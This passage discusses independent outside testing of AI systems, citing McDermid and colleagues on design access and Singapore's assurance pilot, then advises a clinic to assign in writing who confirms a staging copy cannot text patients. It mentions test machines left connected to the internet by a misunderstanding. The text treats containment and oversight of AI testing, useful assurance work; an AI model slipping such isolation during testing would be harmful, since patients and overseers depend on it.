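Outside testers can examine several firms' parts under confidentiality agreements, and they have less reason than a supplier to overlook a fault. McDermid and colleagues explain that in traditional safety engineering, developers do much of the analysis themselves because it requires seeing the design, and that the scrutiny is generally more independent when the possible harm is greater. Outsiders still depend on the firms for access, and some testers in Singapore's assurance pilot had to work without detailed traces.

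Hiring an outside tester also adds the risk of a misunderstanding between the parties, like the one that left Anthropic's test machines connected to the internet. If the clinic hires a tester, they should agree in writing on who will check that the staging copy cannot send texts to patients.
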